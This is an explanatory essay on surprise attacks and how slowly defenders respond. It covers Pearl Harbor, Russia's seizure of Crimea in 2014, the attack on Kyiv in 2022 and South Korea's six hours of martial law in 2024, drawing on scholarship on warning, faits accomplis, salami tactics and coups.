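The United States had plenty of warning. American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages, including a September 1941 request for the consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay in Pearl Harbor. On 27 November Washington sent commanders in Hawaii a message labelled a war warning. The army commander worried mainly about sabotage, so he parked his aircraft close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack, radar operators reported a large formation of aircraft about fifty minutes before the first bombs fell. The officer on duty assumed they were American bombers due from California.

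Roberta Wohlstetter, whose 1962 book on Pearl Harbor founded the modern study of surprise attack, concluded that the Americans had never had such a complete intelligence picture of an enemy. She explained their failure by distinguishing signals from noise. Signals are evidence of the coming attack, while noise is everything else that arrives with them, including evidence for other attacks. For example, Japan had also asked its consulates about ships in other ports, so the Honolulu message did not stand out until after the attack. According to HistoryNet, a history magazine's website, American intelligence officials generally expected Japan to strike first somewhere near Japan. They had good evidence for this, and Japan did attack Malaya and the Philippines.

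The political scientist Richard Betts thinks better analysis would not solve the problem of surprise attack, because noise is only part of it. His article *Analysis, War, and Decision* attributes the major failures of attack warning mainly to the psychology of leaders, and only secondarily to analysts who missed relevant data. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) describes leaders who received clear warnings before many of the wars he studied and failed to act on them. In his review of the book, Emilio Meneses adds that if leaders decide or the armed forces mobilise too late, the defender suffers much the same damage as if there had been no warning. The victims in Betts's cases always knew that an attack was possible, but in 1940 the French did not know how the Germans would attack, and in 1941 Stalin did not know when they would attack and the Americans did not know where the Japanese would.

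Leaders delay partly because they want to be sure. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that people can't rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", and that by then it is usually too late (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (2024), Copple similarly criticizes military plans that rely on an unambiguous warning, with Pearl Harbor as one of two case studies.

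A stronger side may also dismiss a warning because the attack looks foolish. Dean Acheson, one of the officials who ran the oil embargo, later recalled thinking that no rational Japanese could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. The war did end in disaster for Japan, but Japan attacked anyway. Wirtz cites the strategist Michael Handel's paradox that a very risky attack can become less risky because the victim doesn't believe anyone would try it. O'Rourke, in *Strategic Military Surprise/Surprise Attack*, adds that a belief in deterrence makes this worse. Officials who assume that their opponent also sees an attack as crazy tend to discount signs that it is preparing one.

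Leaders may also believe a warning and still hold back for fear of provoking the attack. Stalin avoided defensive measures in 1941 for this reason. *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (Gat 2024) describes the same fear in Israel in 1973, when commanders delayed moving tanks forward on the Egyptian front because Egypt might have thought Israel was about to attack. The American experience with Japan suggests that such fears are sometimes justified.

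Israel did better on its other front. Its intelligence service did not expect a war, but the army prepared for what Syria was able to do without first settling what Syria intended. In the week before the attack, the army sent an extra brigade to the Golan Heights, on the Syrian border, and raised the number of tanks there from 77 to 177. Gat credits this reinforcement, together with a reserve brigade that the army had moved closer to the front earlier that year, with saving the Golan.

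### How often surprise works

Most major wars since 1939 have begun with a surprise attack. Gat lists thirteen twentieth-century attempts to open a war by surprise, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and finds that all succeeded at first.

That record may be misleading, because an attacker who finds the defender ready can call off the attack, and it then never appears on such a list. Gat thinks this objection has little substance, because every decision to go ahead still ended in success. But attackers who go ahead only when the defender looks unready should succeed most of the time. Meneses notes that an aggressor can cancel as often as it likes, so nobody can prove that a warning worked. Attackers can also postpone. In 2022 American intelligence announced the date of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Gat notes that Russia then delayed it by two days.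 After a longer delay, an analyst who correctly predicted the original date seems to have raised a false alarm, and fewer people listen the next time.

Gat's list is less informative about who wins in the end. Four of the thirteen attackers clearly got what they wanted: Japan in 1904, China against India in 1962, Israel in 1967 and the Soviet Union in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Five clearly failed: Germany and Japan in 1941, North Korea in 1950, Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1990. The other four had mixed results. Egypt, for instance, lost ground later in the 1973 war but recovered the Sinai through the peace that followed.

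In all five failures, the attacker could not reach the forces that reversed the attack. Argentina took the Falkland Islands in a day but could not attack the British fleet across the Atlantic. North Korea nearly overran the South before American reinforcements arrived from overseas. The successful attackers either beat the forces that could have reversed the attack or wanted so little that their opponents let them keep it. Japan's victory over Russia, which took a year and a half, was partly of the second kind, since Russia had far more troops but no longer wanted to use them.

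### When to use a surprise

An actor with a secret advantage must decide whether to use it now or save it. In the Second World War, Britain controlled Germany's spies in the country and let them send home a good deal of true information, so Germany came to trust them. In 1944 Britain used them to mislead Germany about where the Allies would land in France. A smaller deception in 1942 would probably have worked too, but Germany might then have stopped believing the spies.

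In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod treats this as a general problem. Using the advantage risks revealing it, so an actor should hold it back until the stakes pass a threshold. He illustrates this with a dice game in which each roll represents the stakes of one event. His figures match a game in which a player can use the advantage once, winning twice the number rolled in dollars, but pays the number rolled each time they wait. A player who uses it on the first roll earns $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher raises the average to $8.25, but waiting for a six leads to an average loss of $3, because the waiting costs more than the prize.

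Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extended the model to advantages that might survive being used, such as a secret flaw in an opponent's software. They define two probabilities. Persistence (P) is the chance that the advantage will still work next year if its owner doesn't use it, and stealth (S) is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner does. Let q be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G the average gain when they do, and w the value today of a dollar next year. The advantage is then worth

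V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

The best threshold is the one that makes V largest. Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, w is 0.9, P is 0.8 and S is 0.4. An actor who waits for a three or higher acts in four years out of six, so q is 2/3, and gains 4.5 on average when it acts. The top of the fraction is 3 and the bottom is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, so V is about 5.77. The second column of the table repeats this calculation for every threshold. The third applies the same formula to an advantage that never expires but works only once, so P is 1 and S is 0. The last column keeps those values but changes the six possible stakes to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, since a few events in international politics matter far more than the rest.

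| Lowest roll on which the actor strikes | P = 0.8, S = 0.4 | P = 1, S = 0 | P = 1, S = 0, doubling stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.47 | 3.50 | 10.50 |
| 2 | 5.75 | 3.92 | 12.16 |
| 3 | 5.77 | 4.29 | 14.29 |
| 4 | 5.43 | 4.55 | 16.97 |
| 5 | 4.58 | 4.58 | 20.00 |
| 6 | 2.94 | 4.00 | 21.33 |

For the one-time advantage, the best threshold rises from three to five, and to six when the stakes are very uneven. An actor with a durable secret that it can use only once should wait until the stakes are highest.

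Persistence also helps to explain Japan's timing. Its naval advantage was known but temporary, and the American building programme was shortening it further. When Axelrod and Iliev set stealth at half of persistence, the best policy is to wait for a roll of four or higher if persistence is 100%, but to strike on any roll if persistence is 40% or lower. Opponents who are closing a gap make the other side's remaining advantage less persistent, which gives it a reason to act sooner. The embargo also raised the stakes. The model doesn't fit perfectly, because it treats the stakes as random, whereas Japan and the United States were each raising them in response to the other.

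Real governments sometimes use an advantage at the wrong time. In 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, China stopped exporting rare earths, which are metals that electronics and car makers need. Japan released the captain within three days. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved the export ban for something more important, because other countries then invested in their own supplies and China lost the ability to do it again. They were too pessimistic about China's position. When China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, foreign carmakers soon ran short, because China's opponents had developed far too little alternative supply despite fifteen years' warning.

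The model also implies that good behaviour in ordinary times is weak evidence of what an actor will do when the stakes are highest. Suppose a country's neighbour is equally likely to be harmless or to be waiting for an opportunity to attack that comes in one year out of a hundred. After ten peaceful years, the probability that the neighbour is waiting has fallen only from 50% to about 47%. If the country knows that no opportunity has come up, the probability should stay at 50%, since both kinds of neighbour would have behaved identically. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their own vulnerability by what they see when stakes are low or moderate. In an earlier article, Axelrod suggests that leaders are likely to make this mistake, and to be overconfident in their predictions just when the stakes become large.

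Restraint during a real crisis is much better evidence, but it may come too late to be useful. Axelrod suggests that treaties can sometimes avoid the problem. If two sides withdraw troops or give up weapons in stages of roughly equal importance, neither ever stands to gain much more by cheating than it did before.

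## Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014

Russia seized Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula in the Black Sea, in less than three weeks in February and March 2014. There was almost no fighting, although the Ukrainian garrison had more soldiers and heavier weapons than the first Russian troops. Western governments responded with sanctions, but these did not make Russia leave, so the response lag had still not ended when Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine eight years later.

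### From the parliament to annexation

A revolution in Kyiv gave Russia its opportunity. On 22 February, after months of protests, Ukraine's parliament removed the pro-Russian president, Viktor Yanukovych, who had fled the capital. Russia already had about 12,000 military personnel in Crimea because it leased a naval base at Sevastopol, and its agreements with Ukraine allowed it to bring in more. *Lessons from Russia's Operations in Crimea and Eastern Ukraine* (Kofman, Migacheva and colleagues, 2017) dates the start of the operation to 22 and 23 February, when Russian special forces and airborne troops left their bases.

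On 27 February about 50 special forces soldiers, posing as a local militia, seized the Crimean parliament. The next day Russian troops took the airport at Simferopol, the regional capital, and began flying in airborne units. More troops came by ship on 1 and 2 March and surrounded Ukrainian bases across the peninsula. They had light vehicles and little firepower, and they mostly waited outside the gates instead of attacking.

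A military exercise hid these movements. On 26 February President Vladimir Putin ordered a surprise inspection of 150,000 troops in other parts of Russia. Many of the transport aircraft that flew during it carried soldiers to a staging area just east of Crimea, while the Russian military district next to Crimea reportedly carried on as usual. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), a think tank, the exercise also seemed designed to discourage other countries from intervening.

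The table lists Russia's moves alongside the responses to them. Most of the sanctions dates come from *A Timeline Of All Russia-Related Sanctions* (Gutterman and Grojec, 2018).

| 2014 | Russia and Crimea | Ukraine | United States and EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Russian soldiers seize the Crimean parliament | A new cabinet takes office | |
| 28 February | Russian soldiers take Simferopol airport | Security council rejects martial law | American and German officials advise against military action |
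| 1–2 March | Reinforcements surround Ukrainian bases | The new navy commander defects | |
| 3 March | | | US suspends trade talks and military cooperation |
| 6 March | Heavier units start to arrive; Crimean parliament sets a referendum for 16 March | | President Obama signs the first sanctions order |
| 17 March | | | EU sanctions 21 people, US 11 |
| 18 March | Russia annexes Crimea | | |
| 24 March | Russian troops are taking the last bases | Government orders its units to leave Crimea | |
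| 29 July | | | EU and US restrict finance for Russian state banks |

Russia annexed Crimea 19 days after seizing its parliament building. The first asset freezes on individuals took effect on day 18, and the broad economic sanctions came on day 152. Kofman and colleagues estimate that Ukraine had lost effective command of its units in Crimea about a week into the operation, so even the March asset freezes came too late to affect the military outcome.

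Russia may not have planned to annex Crimea initially. The Crimean parliament first set its referendum for 25 May, then moved it to 30 March and finally to 16 March. On 4 March Putin said that Russia had no plans to annex Crimea. This may have been a lie, but Kofman and colleagues think Russia's leaders may have decided to annex it only after seeing that nobody was resisting. If so, the slow response increased Russia's ambitions as well as helping it achieve them.

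### Why Ukraine held back

Ukraine had at least 15,000 military personnel in Crimea, with 41 tanks and 160 infantry fighting vehicles. At the end of February, Russia's fighting troops there were one incomplete naval infantry brigade and several hundred special forces soldiers.

Ukraine's security council met on 28 February to decide what to do, and Euromaidan Press' *Could Ukraine have fought off Crimean occupation* (2019) gives an abridged English transcript. The acting defence minister, Ihor Teniukh, said that at most 2,000 of the troops in Crimea would obey an order to use their weapons. RFE/RL's *Behind Closed Doors* quotes his explanation that most of the troops there were local people who served for the wage. He could gather about 5,000 combat-ready soldiers from the whole country, but expected the Russians to destroy them if he sent them to Crimea. He also counted 38,000 Russian troops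 along Ukraine's border, some of whom could reach Kyiv within a day.

Oleksandr Turchynov, the acting president, proposed martial law, but nobody else voted for it. Others feared Russia would use it as an excuse to invade the rest of Ukraine, as they believed it had used Georgia's actions in 2008. The head of the security service reported that American and German officials, who had similar intelligence, were asking Ukraine not to act.

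Some of the council's information was wrong. Teniukh put the Russian force in Crimea at more than 20,000, and Yulia Tymoshenko, who led the largest party, said the Russians outnumbered the Ukrainians there ten to one. But Kofman and colleagues' figures imply that Ukraine still had the larger force for several more days. A little resistance had some effect. When Ukraine sent up fighter aircraft on 28 February, Russia stopped moving attack helicopters into Crimea. When 300 unarmed Ukrainian soldiers later marched out of Belbek air base with Western journalists, the Russians at the checkpoint fired into the air and called their superiors for orders.

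Even so, the council was probably right to doubt its own troops. The navy commander changed sides a day after his appointment, and most of the garrison chose to stay in Crimea after the annexation. A failed attack could have started the wider war the council feared, at a time when Ukraine could not defend Kyiv.

### Why nobody else reversed it

In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. It did not oblige anyone to fight for Ukraine. Turchynov later recalled that the Americans and British did not want to provoke a full-scale war in Europe, and that "Ukraine wasn't given a single bullet", according to the Kyiv Independent's *Could Ukraine have stopped Russia's illegal annexation of Crimea in 2014* (2025).

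Western officials also misread Russia's denials. They thought Putin might be leaving himself room to back down, so they urged caution during the one week when Russia's position in Crimea was still weak.

The sanctions of March 2014 applied to individuals and one bank. Every EU member had to agree to anything stronger, and several depended heavily on Russian gas. The members agreed on 29 July to restrict finance, arms sales and oil technology, twelve days after a missile fired from separatist-held eastern Ukraine brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 and killed all 298 people on board. By then Russia was also backing a war in eastern Ukraine, so these sanctions were not a response to Crimea alone.

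From 6 March Russia moved in artillery, air defences and anti-ship missiles. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *The Crimean Operation*, Russian flags reportedly flew over all 193 Ukrainian military sites on the peninsula by 26 March. Reversing the seizure would then have meant attacking a nuclear power on land it claimed as its own. Russia had consolidated its gain before the first economic sanctions, and quite possibly before the first sanctions of any kind.

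### Taking territory instead of demanding it

A fait accompli is a limited gain taken without consent, in the hope that the loser will accept it rather than fight. In coercion, by contrast, a state uses threats to make the owner hand something over, as Germany did to get the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia in 1938. In outright conquest, or brute force, an attacker overruns a whole country and leaves no government there to accept or refuse, as Iraq tried to do in Kuwait in 1990.

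In slides for the research company NSI (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman points out that a state needs credible threats to coerce an opponent but not to carry out a fait accompli. Its threats matter afterwards, when it wants to keep what it has taken. By then the victim has to decide whether to start the fighting. *Salami Tactics* (2021) quotes the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing on this reversal: "The former defender is now the potential challenger". In Crimea, Ukrainian troops would have had to shoot first at Russian soldiers who were mostly standing outside Ukrainian bases.

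In *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017), Altman compared how often states gain territory by seizing it and by threatening its owner. He defined a land grab as a state using its forces to take part of another state's territory, and counted attempts to conquer entire states separately. A cession counted as coerced if the owner gave up territory after a publicly declared threat. From 1918 to 2016, he found 112 land grabs and 13 coerced cessions. A draft of the article had 105 and 12, nearly the same ratio.

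Those figures somewhat exaggerate the advantage of the fait accompli because the count leaves out threats made in private. Seizing territory is also easier than keeping it, and Argentina held the Falkland Islands for only ten weeks. Still, private threats would have to be very common to close a gap of almost nine to one.

Altman's 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. Its main finding, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), is that large conquests became rarer after 1945 but small seizures continued. Before 1945, states that wanted territory often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. More recently, they have tended to seize a small area and try to avoid a war. This is partly good news about balancing, because would-be conquerors now usually limit themselves to gains that others might tolerate.

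States that attempt a fait accompli sometimes misjudge what others will tolerate. Altman traces many wars since 1945 to attempts that went wrong. In 1999, for instance, Pakistani troops occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, and India fought for more than two months to drive them out.

The figures of 112 land grabs and 175 attempts don't give a success rate, because a seizure can last for decades or a few weeks. But threats alone seem unlikely to undo a seizure. Of ten threats of force to make an opponent reverse a fait accompli, only one worked. This is probably because a government that has just seized something has already convinced itself that its opponent is too weak or timid to fight, and it doesn't easily change its mind.

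According to War on the Rocks, Ahmer Tarar, another political scientist, explains the fait accompli as the result of a commitment problem, in which a promise not to seize territory isn't believable. Surprise makes breaking the promise more tempting. Suppose a territory is worth 100 to its owner, and a war over it would do the owner 20 worth of damage. If the owner is prepared, it has a 70% chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50, so the owner will concede at most half of the territory in negotiations. If the other side instead seizes the territory by surprise and digs in, the owner's chance of winning it back falls to 40%. Fighting is then worth only 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20, so the owner would rather lose up to 80% of the territory than go to war. The attacker can therefore get an extra 30% of the territory by surprise, which it would lose by announcing its demands first.

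Ukraine's prime minister, Arseniy Yatseniuk, came close to describing this problem at the meeting on 28 February. He suggested offering Crimea more autonomy, including a share of tax revenue, but admitted that Russia would not be interested, since it was already taking much more than he could offer.

### The attack on Kyiv in 2022

On 24 February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine from several directions and tried to capture Kyiv. On the first morning helicopters landed Russian airborne troops at Hostomel airport, on the edge of the city, so that transport planes could bring in more. The same method had worked at Simferopol eight years earlier. This time Ukrainian forces counterattacked within hours and shelled the runway, and the planes never landed. Russian armoured columns then stalled on the roads north of Kyiv. On 29 March Russia announced that it would scale back its operations there, and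 by 2 April, 37 days after the invasion began, its troops had left the Kyiv region.

Other countries responded much faster in 2022 than they had in 2014. The EU sanctioned Russian officials on 23 February, after Russia recognised two separatist regions of Ukraine as independent. Within a day of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the EU and the United States had imposed sanctions on major Russian banks. By 28 February they had blocked dealings with Russia's central bank, which froze about $300 billion of its reserves. Germany, which had refused to send weapons, promised anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles on 26 February. The next day, the EU agreed for the first time to pay for arms for a country at war.

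Part of the explanation is that Russia wanted much more. In 2014 it had taken a peninsula of about two million people, many of them sympathetic to Russia, and now it was trying to overthrow the government of a country of about 40 million. Its neighbours had good reason to wonder whether they would be next. The size of Russia's earlier moves had also affected the response to them. Its war with Georgia in 2008 brought EU statements but no sanctions, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Timeline of EU sanctions* (2025) records, even though Georgia asked for them.

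Western governments also had months of warning before the 2022 invasion. From late 2021 American officials shared intelligence about the Russian build-up with allies and the public, and the United States and EU used the time to draft sanctions. The sanctions were close to a pre-arranged response, although governments still had to decide whether to impose them. Britain began flying anti-tank missiles to Ukraine on 17 January 2022. But warning was not enough by itself, as Germany had received the same warnings and changed its policy on weapons only after the invasion.

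Ukraine spent eight years preparing before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In 2014 its defence minister could find 5,000 combat-ready soldiers. By 2022 it had about 200,000 people in its armed forces. Many had fought in the east, and Western officers had trained thousands of them. The United States had been supplying Javelin anti-tank missiles since 2018.

It is hard to say how much each of these differences mattered, since they all came at once, but the order of events gives some indication. Sanctions could not stop armoured columns already on the road, and most of the weapons promised after the invasion had not arrived when Ukrainian troops fought at Hostomel. Kyiv's survival in the first days therefore depended mostly on Ukraine's own forces and earlier preparations. Their resistance also gave other governments time to send more weapons. Some American officials had expected Kyiv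 to fall within days, and if it had, there might have been no Ukrainian army left to supply.

The response did not reverse all of Russia's gains, and at the end of 2022 Russia still held most of the land in southern Ukraine that connects it to Crimea.

### Gains too small to fight over

Moving fast is only one way for a state to keep opponents from balancing against it. It can also take many small steps, none of which its opponents consider worth a war. This is known as salami tactics, because the state takes what it wants one slice at a time.

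Suppose a defender would lose 10 units by resisting a seizure, counting both money and the risk of war, but only 6 by allowing it. If it judges each seizure separately, it will allow every one. After ten seizures it has lost 60, six times what it would have lost by resisting once. If resisting the first seizure would have prevented all the others, the defender should have resisted even if it saw only an 8% chance that the other nine would follow, because its expected loss from allowing the first was 6 + 0.08 × 54, or about 10.3. Governments often don't reason this way, because they bear the losses from resisting at once, while later losses may fall on their successors. The state making the seizures can also claim each time that it will stop there, and occasionally the claim is true.

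China has made gains of this kind in the South China Sea. It took the western Paracel Islands from South Vietnam in 1974, occupied six reefs in the Spratly Islands in 1988, began building on Mischief Reef in 1995, and took control of Scarborough Shoal in 2012. Each operation was fairly quick, but the whole series took almost four decades. None of these gains seemed worth a war to the United States.

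The arithmetic of delay therefore doesn't describe every route to dominance. It applies only if opponents start to respond when an actor makes its first move, so that the actor must move faster than they do. If each step is too small to provoke a response, the actor can move slowly.

But the time between steps also helps opponents. Crimea was small enough that nobody went to war to recover it, but its seizure alarmed Ukraine into rebuilding its army and NATO into moving troops east. When Russia tried to take the rest of Ukraine, it faced a far stronger opponent. Salami tactics keep working only if each step is too small to provoke military preparations as well as war, and the seizure of Crimea was too large for that.

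Acting gradually and covertly can also go wrong within a single campaign. In the spring of 2014 Russia encouraged protests and local militants in eastern Ukraine instead of sending an invasion force. It hoped to make Kyiv give the regions more autonomy and Russia more influence over them. Ukraine arrested protest leaders and then fought the armed groups that replaced them. Kofman and colleagues describe Russia's part as a series of improvisations. By late August Russia had to send regular army units to get the concessions it wanted.

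### Tripwires

Altman's work suggests that one remedy is to draw clearer red lines, the limits that a state warns its opponent not to cross. In his dissertation, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, he argues that a fait accompli is most likely where a red line leaves a grey area, because a challenger can then take something without clearly crossing the line. In 2014, no other country had drawn a red line around Crimea and promised to defend it by force.

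A state can make its red line clearer with a tripwire, a small force that cannot hold the territory but whose deaths would probably bring its own country into the war. Altman's slides for NSI present tripwires as a remedy for faits accomplis, because the attacker must then escalate by killing a powerful country's soldiers to take the land. The American, British and French garrisons in West Berlin served as tripwires during the Cold War. They were far too small to defend the city, but the Soviet Union never attacked them. When it wanted to force them out in 1948, it blocked the roads and railways, and the Western powers supplied the city by air.

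In 2017 NATO sent multinational battle groups of roughly a thousand soldiers each to Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. Michael Kofman, who co-wrote the Crimea study, called conquest by fait accompli a central problem in American defence planning in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy* (2020). Russia has not invaded any of the four countries, but this is weak evidence that the battle groups deterred it, because it had not invaded them in the years before 2017 when they were already in NATO.

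Tripwires have several limits. A thousand soldiers cannot cover every island or every kilometre of border, so an attacker may find a place to seize without meeting them. If the attacker does kill some of them, their government must still decide whether to go to war, and it may prefer to bring the rest home. A tripwire also does little against moves that kill nobody, like the blockade of Berlin. Ukraine had thousands of its own soldiers in Crimea, and Russia took the peninsula by surrounding them, mostly without shooting.

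## South Korea's six hours of martial law in 2024

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament, the National Assembly. The Assembly voted to end martial law about two and a half hours later, and Yoon gave in six hours after his declaration. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* treats this as a self-coup, in which a leader already in office illegally disables other parts of the state to gain more power.

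### The night by the clock

Yoon had won the presidency in 2022 by less than one percentage point, and opposition parties held 192 of the Assembly's 300 seats. In a televised address he accused them of paralysing the government and said he had to eradicate "pro-North Korea forces".

The table follows the timeline in *South Korea's Political Turmoil* (Hong, Ju and colleagues, 2024). The timeline uses the times when the Yonhap news agency posted its reports, so some events happened a little earlier than listed.

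| Time | Minutes elapsed | Yoon's side | His opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:25 | 0 | Yoon declares martial law | |
| 22:41 | 16 | Defence minister summons military commanders | |
| 22:49 | 24 | | Han Dong-hoon, leader of Yoon's own party, opposes the declaration |
| 22:56 | 31 | | Lee Jae-myung, leader of the main opposition party, asks people to come to the Assembly |
| 23:04 | 39 | Police close the Assembly's entrances | |
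| 23:25 | 60 | Army chief bans all political activity, including the Assembly's | |
| 00:07 | 102 | Soldiers enter the Assembly grounds | Staff and civilians try to block them |
| 00:45 | 140 | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building | |
| 00:49 | 144 | | The Assembly opens its session |
| 01:01 | 156 | | Lawmakers vote 190 to 0 to lift martial law |
| 03:41 | 316 | Soldiers begin to leave the grounds | |
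| 04:28 | 363 | Yoon says he will lift martial law | |

Sources differ slightly on when martial law began. Chung Min Lee's *Yoon's Failed Political Coup and South Korea's Mounting Crisis* (2024) gives 22:23, while the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* gives 22:27. Yoon spoke for several minutes, so one time is probably when his speech began and the other when he declared martial law.

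Accounts also disagree about how long martial law lasted, because some count until the vote and others until Yoon's announcement. The cabinet still had to end it formally. Many accounts say it did so at about 04:30, and Yonhap reported it at 05:03. The Assembly's speaker, Woo Won-shik, said at 01:15 that all the soldiers had left the building, but many stayed on the grounds until after 03:41.

Lee Jae-myung livestreamed his journey to the Assembly on YouTube. He warned viewers that soldiers would probably come to arrest lawmakers and asked them to join him there. Police were turning some lawmakers away at the gates by then, so Lee, Woo and others climbed over the wall. Inside the main building, staff piled furniture against the doors. Soldiers broke in through the windows 16 minutes before the vote but never reached the chamber. Woo still waited for the motion to go through proper procedure,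 so that nobody could later call the vote invalid.

### Why the response was so fast

South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of the National Assembly asks for it. *A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea* (Won, 2024) describes this power as a safeguard in the 1987 constitution, which the country adopted when it became a democracy. Lawmakers therefore already knew that they could overrule Yoon by gathering 151 votes in the chamber.

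This was a pre-arranged response, but it was less automatic than the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast, because legislators still had to get to the National Assembly and vote. They had little to negotiate, because the main opposition party's 170 seats were enough to pass the motion, and 18 members of Yoon's party also voted for it. Unlike Ukraine in 2014, they did not have to wait for foreign governments. American officials first commented half an hour after the vote.

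Lawmakers and citizens also understood quickly what was happening. South Korea's last period of martial law had begun in 1979, under a military-backed government, and many people remembered it. Opposition politicians had been warning since the summer of 2024 that Yoon might declare martial law. People who had already thought about martial law needed only minutes to decide what to do about it, which fits John Boyd's claim that orientation matters more than raw speed.

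GIGA (2025), a German research institute, attributes the lawmakers' success in reaching the Assembly building to a delay in mobilising the troops. Part of the delay was deliberate. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who handled requests to fly over central Seoul, held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell him what they were for. Another colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, later testified that he told reinforcements not to cross the bridge that leads to the Assembly. The Australian Institute of International Affairs reports that some units held back because military lawyers repeatedly advised that the martial law was illegal.

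Civilians added to the delay by blocking the soldiers at the gates, and some stood in front of armoured vehicles. The Constitutional Court later said in its ruling that the Assembly could vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

It is hard to say which of these mattered most, because the margin was small. Soldiers entered the grounds 54 minutes before the vote. If Kim had approved the helicopters immediately, and nothing else had changed, the first soldiers would have had about an hour and a half to find and empty the chamber.

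### Coups as contests over expectations

*Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, explains more generally why some coups collapse within hours by treating a military coup as a coordination problem. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI research group Forethought, summarised the argument in episode 46 of Daniel Filan's podcast (2025). Most soldiers don't want to fight others from their own army or kill civilians, so in a crisis they try to end up on the winning side, and each has to guess what the rest will do. Before a coup, even soldiers who hate the government obey it because they expect everyone else to. The plotters must instead make soldiers believe that the coup has already succeeded.

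A simple calculation shows how much expectations can matter. Suppose an officer gains 10 from being on the winning side and loses 30 from being on the losing side. If the coup's chance of success is p, joining it is worth 10p − 30(1 − p), and resisting it is worth 10(1 − p) − 30p. Joining is the better choice if p is above 50%. Now suppose the officer also values defending the constitution at 8, whoever wins. The threshold rises only to 60%. An officer who would much prefer the coup to fail will still join it after hearing convincing evidence that it will succeed.

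Singh drew on about 300 hours of interviews with people involved in coups in Ghana and a dataset of coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000. He noticed that plotters often capture a radio station early, though it has no military value. They use it to announce that the old government has fallen and that senior generals support them. The announcement has to be believable, so they avoid claiming that the whole country is on their side. Then they seize a few important buildings. If nobody contradicts them, people can take the silence as proof that the announcement is true.

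An easier method for generals is to call a meeting of senior officers and tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup. Some have agreed and others have been vague, but each officer sees that nobody objects. In Singh's data, coup attempts led by the most senior officers succeeded about two-thirds of the time, compared with less than a third for those led by the lowest ranks.

Generals also command more troops, so the difference between ranks doesn't prove that expectations matter more than force. The failed Soviet coup of August 1991, which Singh also studied, is better evidence. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, so they had far more force than their opponents. But they let the main television news broadcast footage of Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, defying them from the top of a tank. Viewers, including soldiers, could see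 that he was resisting and that nobody had stopped him.

Yoon made a similar mistake. He had the advantage of being president, and he announced martial law on every channel. But within about half an hour the leaders of both main parties had publicly rejected it, his own party's leader first. Television stations kept broadcasting, and thousands of people watched Lee climb the wall. Soldiers outside the Assembly could learn from their phones that the outcome was still undecided, and people deciding whether to join the crowd could see that one had already gathered.

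Singh's theory doesn't explain everything about that night. Kim held up the helicopters before anyone knew who would win, and he seems to have done it because the request looked improper. Under the theory, most soldiers in a coup will wait and see, and it matters which side that helps. Yoon needed soldiers to force their way through a crowd and stop lawmakers from voting, so soldiers who did nothing helped the Assembly. In a typical military coup, a few units seize the capital while the rest of the army stays in barracks. Inaction then helps the plotters, which is why a minority can win. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could be enough if the rest cannot find out that they all oppose the coup.

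### Could a better-prepared attempt have succeeded?

GIGA argues that South Korea's quick recovery does not prove its democracy is safe. It says "a less amateurish attempt might have allowed Yoon to establish an elected dictatorship", partly because he had put loyal officers in important commands. The Australian Institute of International Affairs thinks that if citizens had not delayed the soldiers, they might have arrested lawmakers before the vote.

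What happened elsewhere that night partly supports this view. Yoon also sent troops to the National Election Commission, because he believed a conspiracy theory about election fraud. The first troops entered its offices within about ten minutes of his speech and met no crowd. If troops had reached the Assembly as quickly, they would have arrived before Lee began to call for help. They would not have needed to arrest all 190 lawmakers, either, because keeping 40 out would have left 150, one short of the number required.

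The court that tried Yoon found that he sent the troops to paralyse the Assembly and arrest leading politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026). A week after the declaration, the commander of the special forces told the Assembly that he had orders to keep it from reaching the number of members it needed. Yoon says that he never meant to stop the vote and declared martial law to warn the public about the opposition's behaviour. His intent matters because, if his account were true, the troops' late arrival would be weak evidence of what a determined president could do.

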